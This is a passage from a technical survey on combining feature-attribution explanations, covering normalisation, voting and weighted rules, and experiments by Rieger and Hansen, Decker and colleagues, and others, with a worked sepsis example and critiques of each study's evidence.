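Method C's scores vary about twice as much as those of A and B, so second-moment scaling shrinks them more and moves the white-cell count from second place to third.

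Standardisation gives the respiratory rate a negative score, although all three methods gave it a positive one. Subtracting a method's mean makes zero stand for an average score instead of no contribution, so any score below the average becomes negative. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn that centring can reverse signs. A clinician who read the standardised scores as ordinary attributions would conclude that the patient's respiratory rate lowered the predicted risk.

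Robust standardisation puts the white-cell count far ahead of lactate. The middle three of method C's scores lie between 0.04 and 0.10, so the interquartile range is only 0.06, and the white-cell count's score of 0.60 becomes 9.0. Extreme scores don't affect the interquartile range, which sets the scale, so they can end up with more influence on the average.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues tested these options on ResNet-18 with twelve attribution methods and 500 images from 50 classes, using five measures. Pixel flipping tests faithfulness by deleting the top-scoring pixels first and tracking the model's output. Random logit compares the map with a map for another class, since a map that is the same for every class gives little information about the prediction. Local Lipschitz estimation measures how much a small change in the image alters the map. Sparseness measures how concentrated the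 scores are, and the pointing game checks whether the top-scoring pixel lies on the object. Lower is better for the first three, and higher is better for the other two.

| Explanation | Pixel flipping | Random logit | Local Lipschitz | Sparseness | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single methods, average result | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.72 |
| Mean, standardisation | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.79 |
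| Mean, second-moment scaling | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.314 | 0.469 | 0.79 |
| Mean, robust standardisation | 0.061 | 0.344 | 1.064 | 0.728 | 0.70 |
| Maximum, standardisation | 0.022 | 0.590 | 0.207 | 0.359 | 0.67 |
| Weighted mean | 0.024 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.526 | 0.76 |

With standardisation or second-moment scaling, the mean did better than the average single method on every measure except sparseness. With robust standardisation, it did worse on three of the five measures. Taking the maximum instead of the mean produced maps that changed less with small changes to the image but were much more alike across classes.

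The weighted mean gives more weight to methods whose maps are stable under noise and consistent across models. It performed about as well as the plain mean but took 49 seconds per explanation instead of about 0.1. Another scheme used a regression trained to predict the object's outline from the twelve maps. Its best version had the highest pointing-game score, 0.81, but its pixel-flipping score, 0.102, was twice as bad as the single methods' average.

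On each of the five measures, at least one single method beat these ensembles, but it was a different method each time. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues see acceptable performance on all five measures as the main benefit of an ensemble. A team that cares mostly about one measure would do better with the best single method for that measure.

### Rules for combining the scores

The mean adds up a feature's scores and divides by the number of methods. The median takes the middle score, so one extreme value cannot move it far. Rieger and Hansen also propose dividing the mean by the spread between methods, which lowers the score of features on which the methods disagree:

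$$\phi_i^{\text{spread}} = \frac{\bar\phi_i}{\sigma_i + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar\phi_i$ is the mean score of feature $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its scores across methods, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by a number close to zero.

Intersection keeps only the features that every method places among its top $k$. With $k = 3$, lactate and blood pressure remain in the sepsis example. If the team also requires a feature's attributions to have the same sign across methods, only lactate remains.

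Voting rules use the order of the features and ignore the size of the scores, so they need no normalisation.

- Borda gives a feature one point for every feature ranked below it and adds up the points across methods.
- Reciprocal rank fusion gives a feature $1/(k + r)$ points from each method, where $r$ is its rank and $k$ is a constant, often 60.
- Kemeny–Young looks for the order that contradicts the methods' rankings on as few pairs of features as possible.
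- Schulze compares features two at a time and follows chains of majority preferences. A chain is as strong as its narrowest majority, and one feature ranks above another if the strongest chain from it to the other is stronger than any chain back.

Kemeny–Young and Schulze differ from a simple pairwise majority only when the majorities form a cycle, such as ranking lactate above blood pressure, blood pressure above age, and age above lactate. Kemeny–Young can be slow because even 20 features have more than two quintillion possible orders. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), which applies such rules to language models that evaluate each other, notes that Kemeny–Young also handles incomplete rankings, which is useful for attributions because LIME often returns only a few features.

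The next table applies the rules to the sepsis scores. The voting rules rank features by the absolute value of their scores, and the spread column is computed with $\varepsilon = 0$.

| Feature | Mean | Median | Mean divided by spread | Borda points | Kemeny–Young and Schulze rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.283 | 0.35 | 2.16 | 10 | 1 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.153 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 5 | 3 |
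| Blood pressure | 0.083 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 8 | 2 |
| Age | 0.113 | 0.10 | 1.72 | 3 | 4 |
| White-cell count | 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 4 | 5 |

Every rule ranks lactate first, but the rankings of the other features mostly differ. The mean ranks the white-cell count second, although methods A and B both rank it last, because C's score of 0.60 is large enough to outweigh theirs. The median ranks it last. Dividing the mean by the spread moves age up to second, because all three methods give it similarly modest scores. That rule favors features with similar scores across methods, even when those scores are low.

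Blood pressure ranks second by Borda count and last by the mean. All three methods give it a score that is fairly large in magnitude, which earns it 8 Borda points, but in the mean, C's negative score cancels much of the positive scores from A and B.

The constants in these rules can affect the ranking as much as the choice of rule. Reciprocal rank fusion produces the same order as Borda when $k = 60$, but when $k = 0$, a single first place counts for so much that the white-cell count overtakes blood pressure, 1.40 points to 1.33.

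### Choosing a rule

A team should choose a rule according to which kind of disagreement the expert needs to know about. If one method may be badly wrong, the median limits its influence. But the median would also hide the white-cell count if only C had picked up a real effect in the model, and no combination rule can distinguish these two cases. To find out which applies, the team would have to change the white-cell count, rerun the model and see how the prediction changes.

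If the methods give a feature opposite signs, neither the mean nor Borda is adequate by itself. A clinician who saw only the mean would think blood pressure hardly mattered, and one who saw only the Borda points would not know that the methods disagree about its direction. The display should mark such features or show the range of scores, whichever rule is used. The team should also choose the rule before looking at the results, so that it can't pick whichever one gives the most plausible ranking.

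Few experiments compare voting rules on attributions. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combined LIME, SHAP and Anchor for random forests on three credit datasets and two health datasets. Anchor explains a prediction with a rule, so they scored each condition in the rule by how few cases satisfied it. They weighted the methods by quality and compared a weighted sum with a Condorcet rule, which relies on pairwise majorities. In the weighted sum, a feature received the inverse square of its rank, which is 1 for first place and ¼ for second. With equal weights, this scoring would again put the white-cell count second in the sepsis example.

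Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum was consistently better, but their evidence is weak. They compared the rules on only five cases per dataset. On faithfulness, the weighted sum had the better average rank on the three credit datasets and Condorcet on the two health datasets. The widest gap was in complexity, where the Condorcet ensemble came last or nearly last every time. However, their formula for complexity uses only the ranks, so any complete ranking without ties gets the same value. The gap may therefore come from how the two rules handle ties and have little to do with how easy the explanations are to read.

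### The early case for averaging

Rieger and Hansen began with a mathematical argument. Suppose that a true explanation $\phi^*$ exists and that $J$ methods estimate it with some error. Then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\lVert \phi^{(j)} - \phi^* \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar\phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\lVert \phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi \rVert^2$$

The average squared error of the methods equals the squared error of their mean plus the spread of the methods around that mean. The spread cannot be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the methods' average squared error.

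The mean can still be less accurate than the best single method. Suppose the true score of the white-cell count is 0.05. Methods A and B are then exactly right and C is off by 0.55, which makes the average squared error 0.101. The mean of 0.233 has a squared error of 0.034, which is lower than that average but higher than the error of A or B. The argument also depends on all the methods estimating the same quantity, but a gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

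Rieger and Hansen's experiments compared the ensembles with the best single method. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and averaged five methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They counted only positive evidence. To test faithfulness, they divided each image into about 300 segments, replaced them with an uninformative baseline in order of their attribution scores, and measured how quickly the network's output fell. A faster fall gives a higher faithfulness score, which is better.

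| Network | Best single method | Mean | Mean divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

Both ensembles beat every individual method on every network, except on ResNet50, where the mean only tied with guided backpropagation, although the paper claims a win there too. The other gains ranged from 0.5 to 3.4 points. The best individual method varied between networks, so a team that had to choose one without testing would probably have done worse than with an ensemble.

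Dividing by the spread added almost nothing, possibly because of the constant $\varepsilon$, which Rieger and Hansen set to ten times the average standard deviation. With such a large constant, the divisor would range only from 1.61 to 1.80 in the sepsis example, and the features would rank in the same order as under the plain mean.

The benefit was smaller on simpler tasks. For small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing, the ensembles performed about as well as the best single methods.

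Rieger and Hansen also tested plausibility by comparing the maps with the regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 images. In their figures, the mean divided by the spread surpassed the best single method on all three networks tested, although they write that the ensembles did not. On ResNet101, for example, it had a cosine similarity of 0.66, against 0.63 for SmoothGrad. An average of only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM reached 0.69 on that network, but they chose this pair because the two had scored best on the same images, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

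### Resistance to manipulated explanations

An attacker may want to hide what a model relies on by making imperceptible changes to an image that alter its explanation but not its prediction. Rieger and Hansen simulated an attacker who knows the whole network but cannot alter it. The attacker adjusts the image until its explanation resembles another image's.

An attack on guided backpropagation had much less effect on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. A defender could therefore gain some protection by keeping the choice of method secret.

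In a harder test, the attacker knew that the defender averaged the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, and attacked that average. Across 100 images, the attack raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.54 for the average, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. The overlap in the top 10% of pixels rose by 0.24 for the average and by 0.40 to 0.49 for single methods. In another test, the attacker tried to erase all importance from a square in the middle of the image. The average kept 31% of the original importance there, compared with 21% for Integrated Gradients, the most resistant single method.

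These results support averaging as only a partial defence, since the attacker still removed more than two thirds of the importance from the square. The attack on the average also changed the images less than the attacks on single methods, with a mean squared change of 0.0013 compared with 0.0027 or more. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of resistance, but it could also mean that the attack was weaker. Averaging offers little protection against someone who can change the network itself, since such attacks fooled all the methods considered in earlier work that Rieger and Hansen cite.

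### Combining explanations across several models

All the ensembles described so far explain one model. Some researchers instead train several models on the same data and combine their explanations to learn which features the data support as predictors. This may be useful to a medical researcher looking for risk factors. But a physician who wants to know why the hospital's model flagged a patient needs an explanation of that model, and including scores from other models would make the explanation less accurate.

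Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, combined explanations of a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a case to the most common class among similar cases. They gave each model its own attribution method, scaled the score vectors to the same length and averaged them. If one model predicted the opposite class, they reversed the signs of its scores so that all three sets referred to the same class.

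They then measured how robust the feature ranking was to small changes in the input. On all five datasets, the combined explanation was less robust than the best single model's. On an income dataset, for instance, the combined explanation scored 75% and the random forest's scored 89%. Vascotto and colleagues still consider the combination a conservative explanation because it draws on three ways of reasoning. They acknowledge that the mean can fail badly, since scores of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$ average to zero.

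Synthetic data allow a more direct test, because the researcher decides how much each feature matters. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2021), in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, generated 45 kinds of dataset and trained four types of model on each. They combined importance scores for whole datasets using the mean, the median and several other rules. Majority voting, which had the lowest error overall, finds the most common rank for each feature and averages the scores from the methods that gave that rank. But when only 20% of the features mattered, its error was 0.031, compared with 0.021 for the mean and 0.022 for SHAP averaged across models. The best rule therefore depended on the share of features that mattered, which a team would not normally know.

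Averaging attributions across models can also produce a result that describes none of the models. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. The models differed in the patients used for training and in the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps coefficients small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy but had different top-ranked genes. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, and never for weakly regularised ones.

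Bensmail then simulated researchers who average the explanations over a range of regularisation strengths and report the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 such reports. A typical list shared 41 genes with its closest single model, but the closest model depended on the range the researcher had chosen. Selecting genes that recur across models, a looser form of intersection, did not prevent the loss. In a reconstruction of a published study with 20 retrained models, the closest model shared only 23 of the 50 reported genes. Anyone who publishes a combined list could check for this by reporting the largest share of the list that any single model supports.

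### Token attributions for language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have merged the scores of existing attribution methods for a language model, though the literature is large enough that one could easily go unnoticed. Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) come closest in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, which combines three signals: how tokens influence each other across the network's layers, how the output curves as the input changes, and how much information is lost when a token is masked. They report that their method is more faithful than existing methods and closer to human annotations. But the three signals are parts of one new method, so the result does not show whether averaging existing methods would help. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also proposes a new token attribution method and compares it with others one by one.

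The preparatory steps are harder for language models than for the sepsis model. Before averaging, a team would need to choose which output to explain and whether the features are tokens, phrases or sentences. A language model produces a sequence of tokens, and Sarpong and Commey list several outputs that a method could explain, including the score of a single token, the probability of the whole sequence and the correctness of the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations with different numbers of tokens are difficult to compare using existing measures, because the number of tokens itself affects the faithfulness test.

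## Choosing the weights by a quality measure

A plain average gives every attribution method the same weight, even one that describes the model poorly in the case being explained. A team can instead choose a quality measure, such as infidelity or average sensitivity, and calculate the weights that give the combined attribution the best score. Decker and colleagues have developed this idea most fully.

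### From a quality measure to a set of weights

The calculation starts with $k$ attribution methods that explain the same prediction. Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide by the method's largest one, which puts all scores between 0 and 1. They then form a weighted sum:

$$\phi^{\omega} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i\,\phi^{i}, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i = 1$$

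This kind of sum does not require absolute values, which discard the signs. *MESD* (2026), a measure of how fair explanations are across subgroups of people, combines methods in the same way but keeps the signs. The user can either set the weights or optimise them.

The quality measure has to be a mean squared error:

$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \gamma_1 \phi - \gamma_2 \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $\gamma_1$ extracts a quantity from the scores, and $\gamma_2$ is the value it should have. For infidelity, $\gamma_1$ adds up the scores of the changed features, and $\gamma_2$ is the resulting change in the model's output. For average sensitivity, $\gamma_1$ leaves the scores unchanged, and $\gamma_2$ is the set of scores for a slightly changed input.

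Because the weights add up to one, the combined explanation's error on any sample is the weighted sum of the individual methods' errors. Squaring this sum and averaging over samples gives $\omega^{\top} A\, \omega$, where $A$ is a table with one row and one column per method. Each diagonal entry is one method's mean squared error. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two methods' errors, which is large when both tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same samples. Finding the weights that minimise $\omega^{\top} A\, \omega$ is a quadratic program, for which standard solvers reliably find the global minimum.

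Suppose there are two methods with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the first method has weight $w$ and the second $1 - w$, the error is

$$0.4w^2 + 0.2w(1-w) + 0.2(1-w)^2 = 0.4w^2 - 0.2w + 0.2$$

This is lowest at $w = 0.25$, so the best weights are 0.25 and 0.75. They reduce the error to 0.175, compared with 0.2 for the better method alone. A plain average also has an error of 0.2, so in this case it is no better than that method.

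The mixture helps here because the shared error of 0.1 is smaller than the better method's own error of 0.2. If the shared error were 0.2 or more, the solver would give the first method a weight of zero. Unlike a plain average, the optimised combination can never do worse than the best single method on the samples used for fitting, because the solver can always give that method all the weight.

To fit the weights for an image by infidelity, Decker and colleagues take these steps:

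1. Run all the attribution methods on the image.
2. Make 50 altered copies, replacing a random fifth of the image with a blurred version each time, and record how far the model's output falls.
3. For each copy and each method, add up the scores in the altered area and subtract the actual fall in output. The difference is the method's error.
4. Average the products of these errors to fill in $A$, and solve for the weights.

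They repeat this for every prediction, so each image has its own weights. A team can also optimise several measures at once by multiplying each measure's table by a number that reflects its priority, then adding the tables together.

Weights estimated from a limited number of samples may do less well on new ones. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$Q(\phi^{\hat\omega}) - \min_{\omega} Q(\phi^{\omega}) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

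where $\hat\omega$ are the estimated weights, $m$ is the number of samples, and $C$ depends on how large the errors can become. Four times as many samples halve the bound, and doubling the number of methods hardly changes it. But the bound is very loose. With seven methods, 50 samples and 95% confidence, the expression for $C$ in their proof makes it at least 3.9 times the largest squared error that any of the methods can make on one sample. The real gap can never exceed that largest error, so the theorem rules nothing out until there are at least 770 samples or so. The evidence that 50 samples are enough comes from the experiments.

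### Results on images

Decker and colleagues tested three sets of weights on 500 random ImageNet images. One set minimised infidelity, another minimised average sensitivity, and the third minimised the sum of the two after scaling. They fitted the weights on 50 samples per image and evaluated them on 200 new ones.

The faithfulness experiment combined seven methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. The table shows infidelity, where lower is better. DeiT and Swin are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The other three networks are convolutional.

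| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Robustness weights | Joint weights | Faithfulness weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.678 | 2.514 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.956 | 2.729 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.335 |

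The faithfulness weights lowered infidelity by 7% to 13% relative to the best single method. The plain mean did worse than the best single method on every network, unlike in Rieger and Hansen's experiments, which used different methods and a different measure.

The improved explanations still predicted the model's behaviour only roughly. On Swin, their scores implied output changes that had a correlation of 0.275 with the actual changes, up from 0.227 for Grad-CAM. The highest correlation on any of the five networks was 0.481.

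For robustness, the team combined seven gradient-based methods, but left out guided backpropagation for MLP-Mixer because that method suits only certain networks. VarGrad, another of the seven, scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. The table shows average sensitivity, and again lower is better.

| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Faithfulness weights | Joint weights | Robustness weights |
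|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.644 | 0.456 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 (guided backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.535 | 0.364 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.471 | 0.427 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.696 | 0.483 | 0.473 |

The robustness weights beat the best single method by 15% to 32%. They also had the lowest maximum sensitivity (the largest change in the scores over all the disturbances), although the team had not optimised for it.

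Results on three collections of medical images were similar but less consistent. On skin lesions, the faithfulness weights had an infidelity of 0.281, compared with 0.321 for Integrated Gradients, the best single method. The joint weights scored 0.322, no better than Integrated Gradients. On blood cells, the joint weights did slightly worse than the plain gradient, at 11.80 compared with 11.60.

Decker and colleagues chose the weights separately for each image, but the best single method in these tables is the one with the best average over all images. A stricter test would also choose the best single method separately for each image, using the same 50 samples. Without this comparison, one cannot tell how much of the gain comes from mixing methods and how much from using different methods for different images.

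All of these measures are automatic. Decker and colleagues describe the combined maps as visually more convincing, but they judged this themselves from a few examples and did not test the maps on people.

### How the weights vary, and what they cost

The fitted weights varied greatly from image to image, covering almost the whole range from 0 to 1 for many methods. Which methods received the most weight also depended on the network. A team therefore could not fit the weights once and reuse them.

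Some of this variation makes sense given the size of the object in the image. In a separate test, Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and how strongly they limited the number of non-zero scores. The versions with fewer non-zero scores received significantly more weight when the object filled less than 20% of the image than when it filled more than 60%.

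Some of the variation may also be noise. In the two-method example, any weight between 0 and 0.5 for the first method keeps the error between 0.175 and 0.2, so a small sampling error in $A$ can change the weights a lot with little effect on quality. Decker and colleagues did not report how much an image's weights change after refitting on new samples.

Variable weights make cases harder for an expert to compare. If one patient's explanation is mostly Integrated Gradients and the next patient's is mostly a plain gradient, the same feature can get different scores because the two explanations measure different quantities. A display could show the weights next to the scores, but few clinicians would know how to interpret the weights.

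Adding more methods soon brought little improvement. On ResNet18, going from two methods to three lowered average sensitivity from 0.52 to 0.43, but going from three to seven lowered it only to 0.41. The third method was guided backpropagation, the most robust of the seven on that network, so the first drop may be due more to that method than to the number of methods. Mixing different types of methods also helped slightly. Combining three gradient methods gave an average sensitivity of 0.65, combining three methods that remove features gave 0.49, and combining all six gave 0.46.

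The computing time depends on the measure. With seven methods on one graphics card, fitting the weights for faithfulness took 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per image, depending on the network, and fitting them for robustness took 7.5 to 37 seconds. Robustness takes longer because every attribution method has to run again on every disturbed copy of the image, while infidelity only needs the model's output for each copy. Half a minute is acceptable for a single X-ray that a radiologist wants to examine, but at that rate a thousand X-rays would take more than eight hours.

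One can also optimise without combining methods. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses a single method and weights its baselines by a fitness score. It reports better results on deletion tests than a uniform average of baselines, but the weighting takes about 5.7 times the computing time and gives no guarantee for any individual image. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) optimise the attribution itself for a faithfulness measure. They report higher faithfulness than other algorithms and good results on other measures. Adjusting every feature's score allows far more freedom than adjusting seven weights, so such a method can fit the chosen measure more closely, including any flaws in the measure.

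### Weighting by neighbouring cases: AGREE

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) turns each method's scores into ranks and averages them, giving more weight to methods that agree well with the others on similar cases. To measure how well two methods agree, it finds the five cases whose explanations by the first method are closest to the patient's, and checks whether those cases are also close according to the second method.

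The researchers tested AGREE by using the combined ranks as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor, which predicts a case's outcome from the five most similar cases. They reasoned that good explanations should help such a predictor, or at least not harm it. AGREE matched or beat a plain average of the ranks on seven of eight datasets when combining explanations of individual predictions, but showed no clear gain when combining explanations of the whole model.

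The seven-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a predictor that ignored the explanations and weighted all features equally did at least as well as AGREE on six of the eight datasets. Some of the gaps between AGREE and the plain average are also tiny. On the Cleveland heart-disease data, AGREE scored 0.60 and the plain average 0.53, but all the accuracies there appear to be fractions of 30, which would make the difference two patients. Pirie and colleagues also do not mention reversing the ranks before using them as weights. Rank 1 belongs to the most important feature, so using the ranks directly would give that feature the least influence.

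More fundamentally, the test measures whether the highlighted features predict the outcome, not whether the model relied on them. A faithful explanation of a model that depends on patient ID numbers would score badly on the test. Weighting by agreement can also reward methods that share a flaw.

The later version of AGREE weights each method by how steadily its explanation changes along a path from the patient to a distant patient in the same class, rather than by agreement. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie's 2025 summary of doctoral work, explains that agreement captured robustness only indirectly, which made the weights less reliable. Random noise can produce measurements that no real patient would have, and in a test on 50 cases, points along these paths were more realistic.

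Pirie compared four ways of using these robustness scores, measuring each by infidelity. The weighted average and the plain mean consistently did better than the median or picking the most robust method. Pirie gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the weights improved on the plain mean.

### Ideas from Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of something that takes a lot of time or resources to test. At each step, an acquisition function scores every candidate setting by its expected result and the uncertainty about that result. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) use acquisition functions without the search. They treat each pixel as a candidate and apply the function once to the mean and standard deviation of that pixel's scores across seven methods, and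 every method keeps the same weight.

Their best rule subtracts half the standard deviation from the mean:

$$\phi_i = \bar\phi_i - 0.5\,\sigma_i$$

Like Rieger and Hansen's division by the spread, this lowers the score of features on which the methods disagree. It can also reverse a score's sign. In the sepsis example, the scores for blood pressure have a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so the new score is −0.02, which reflects the disagreement between the methods more than the patient's blood pressure.

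Mahlau and Nolde tested the rules on ResNet18 with 2,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 pictures of German traffic signs. They measured quality with insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from random noise, adds the top-scoring pixels first and tracks how quickly the model's output rises, so a higher score is better. Deletion works like pixel flipping, so a lower score is better.

| Rule | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Traffic signs insertion | Traffic signs deletion |
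|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| Mean minus half the spread | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Expected improvement | 0.3397 | 0.0298 | 0.6681 | 0.0673 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.3098 | 0.0304 | 0.6306 | 0.0817 |

The traffic signs are a fairer test than ImageNet, because Mahlau and Nolde had tuned the rules on ImageNet. On the traffic signs, the best rule raised the insertion score by less than 1%. The last two rules, which are standard acquisition functions, both did worse than the plain mean.

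Another of their experiments supports choosing the methods with care. They began with the best single method and added the others in order of quality. The insertion score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh methods, and the deletion score was best with only two methods. They still recommend using every available method, since testing each one is tedious and the losses were small. Decker and colleagues' program selects methods automatically by giving poor ones little or no weight.

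### Averaging Shapley values over similar patients

In their 2020 paper, Bhatt and colleagues also considered weighting two methods to minimise average sensitivity. They concluded that giving one method all the weight is best, but they minimised an upper bound on the sensitivity rather than the sensitivity itself. A mixture can be less sensitive than either method alone. For example, if a small disturbance shifts one method's score for lactate by 1 and the other method's score for age by 1, an equal mixture shifts both scores by ½. The mixture therefore moves a Euclidean distance of about 0.71, compared with 1 for each method.

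Their main proposal combines explanations of several patients by one method. Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents, or AVA, finds the cases most similar to the patient and averages their Shapley values, giving closer cases more weight:

$$\phi^{\text{AVA}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{z} \phi^{\text{SHAP}}(z)/\rho(x,z)}{\sum_{z} 1/\rho(x,z)}$$

The sums run over the nearest neighbours $z$, and $\rho(x,z)$ is the distance between the two cases. Bhatt and colleagues compare this to a doctor drawing on experience with past patients.

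One test of AVA used a sepsis model with 17 features from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. AVA lowered average sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.31 in that test, from 0.16 to 0.07 on a dataset of incomes, and from 0.22 to 0.13 on a dataset of iris flowers.

On the sepsis model, however, the explanations became more complex. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by the entropy of the features' shares of the total score, which is zero if one feature has the whole score and highest if all features score the same. The entropy rose from 2.33 to 2.61, equivalent to spreading the score evenly over about 14 features instead of 10. An intensive-care physician would get explanations that are steadier but harder to read.

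AVA averages the Shapley values of a patient's neighbours and leaves out the patient's own, so the scores add up to the neighbours' typical prediction, which may differ from the patient's. If a patient has a lactate of 4 and the neighbours mostly have 2, AVA will tend to understate the role of lactate. Such unusual patients may be the ones whose predictions a physician most wants explained. AVA's lower sensitivity follows almost automatically from its design, because similar patients share many neighbours. Bhatt and colleagues did not report AVA's faithfulness.

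In *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019) tested an earlier version of AVA, whose neighbours were instead the ten training cases that most influenced the model's error on the case in question. They checked how many of a decision tree's important features each explanation recovered. AVA recovered more in 36 of 40 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. But the tree was a separate model, so the test could not show which features the explained model used.

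The 2020 paper offers two further procedures for making explanations simpler. The first moves step by step between the individual explanations and their mean for as long as complexity falls. The second looks for the least complex point on the line between each pair of explanations, then repeats the search with the points it finds. On a single image of a handwritten digit, the second procedure reached a complexity of 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the best single method, or roughly 25 pixels instead of 40.

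Such mixtures can be simpler than both of the explanations they combine only if the methods give some feature opposite signs. If two methods score a pair of features (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the mean is (1, 0), which has a complexity of zero. The second feature's scores cancel out, so the mean hides the conflict between the methods.

### When the measure is the wrong one

An optimised ensemble is only as good as the measure used to choose its weights. Optimising for robustness alone would give all the weight to a method that returned the same scores for every patient. Guided backpropagation has a milder form of this problem, because its maps depend little on a network's learned parameters. It was the most robust single method on three of the five networks in Decker and colleagues' tests. Weights fitted for robustness may therefore favour it because of this insensitivity, which also makes it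 a poor explanation of the network.

In their tables, weights optimised for one quality can do worse than the plain mean on another. The robustness weights had slightly higher infidelity than the plain mean on all three convolutional networks in the faithfulness tests. The faithfulness weights fell further behind on robustness, with an average sensitivity of 0.792 on MobileNetV2, compared with 0.586 for the plain mean. The joint weights would be a better choice for a team that cares about both qualities, since they beat the plain mean on every network in both tables. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise rank methods on several measures at once because the measures conflict.

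Two measures of the same quality can also disagree. Decker and colleagues ran a second test of faithfulness, which removes the most important pixels in steps and records the average change in the model's confidence. More negative scores are better. The weights optimised for faithfulness scored −9.50, behind the plain mean at −9.57 and VarGrad alone at −9.84. They beat the mean until 40% of the pixels had been removed, then fell behind. The weights optimised for robustness did best, at −10.37. A team that reports only the measure it optimised can therefore overstate the improvement, and should also report at least one measure that wasn't used to fit the weights.

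Even with infidelity as the only measure, the weights for a given model and prediction depend on how one changes the input. In the earlier example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with unscaled scores, the plain gradient gets all the weight if every change sets one feature to zero, and Integrated Gradients gets all the weight if every change sets both to zero. If the two kinds of change are equally common, the best weights are 0.8 for Integrated Gradients and 0.2 for the gradient, and the combined scores are 0.6 each.

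Blurring is a questionable change for medical images because it removes fine lines and texture but leaves a large, even shadow almost as it was. If a model detects fluid around the lungs by such a shadow, blurring the area may hardly affect the output, and the fitted weights would then favour maps that give the shadow a low score. A radiologist could suggest a change that would remove the finding, such as replacing the area with healthy tissue. Physicians could likewise choose the baseline for the sepsis model.

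Decker and colleagues also show that the distance between an explanation and one based on domain knowledge has the same squared-error form, so the same program could fit the weights to an expert mask. This would optimise plausibility, so if the model relied on something outside the mask, the solver would give more weight to methods that failed to show it.

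## When a combined explanation adds nothing

Several of the ensembles described so far did no better than the best single method. In the faithfulness tests by Decker and colleagues, for instance, the plain mean scored below the best single method on all five networks. Whether merging helps depends on how large the methods' errors are and how much those errors have in common.

### What averaging guarantees

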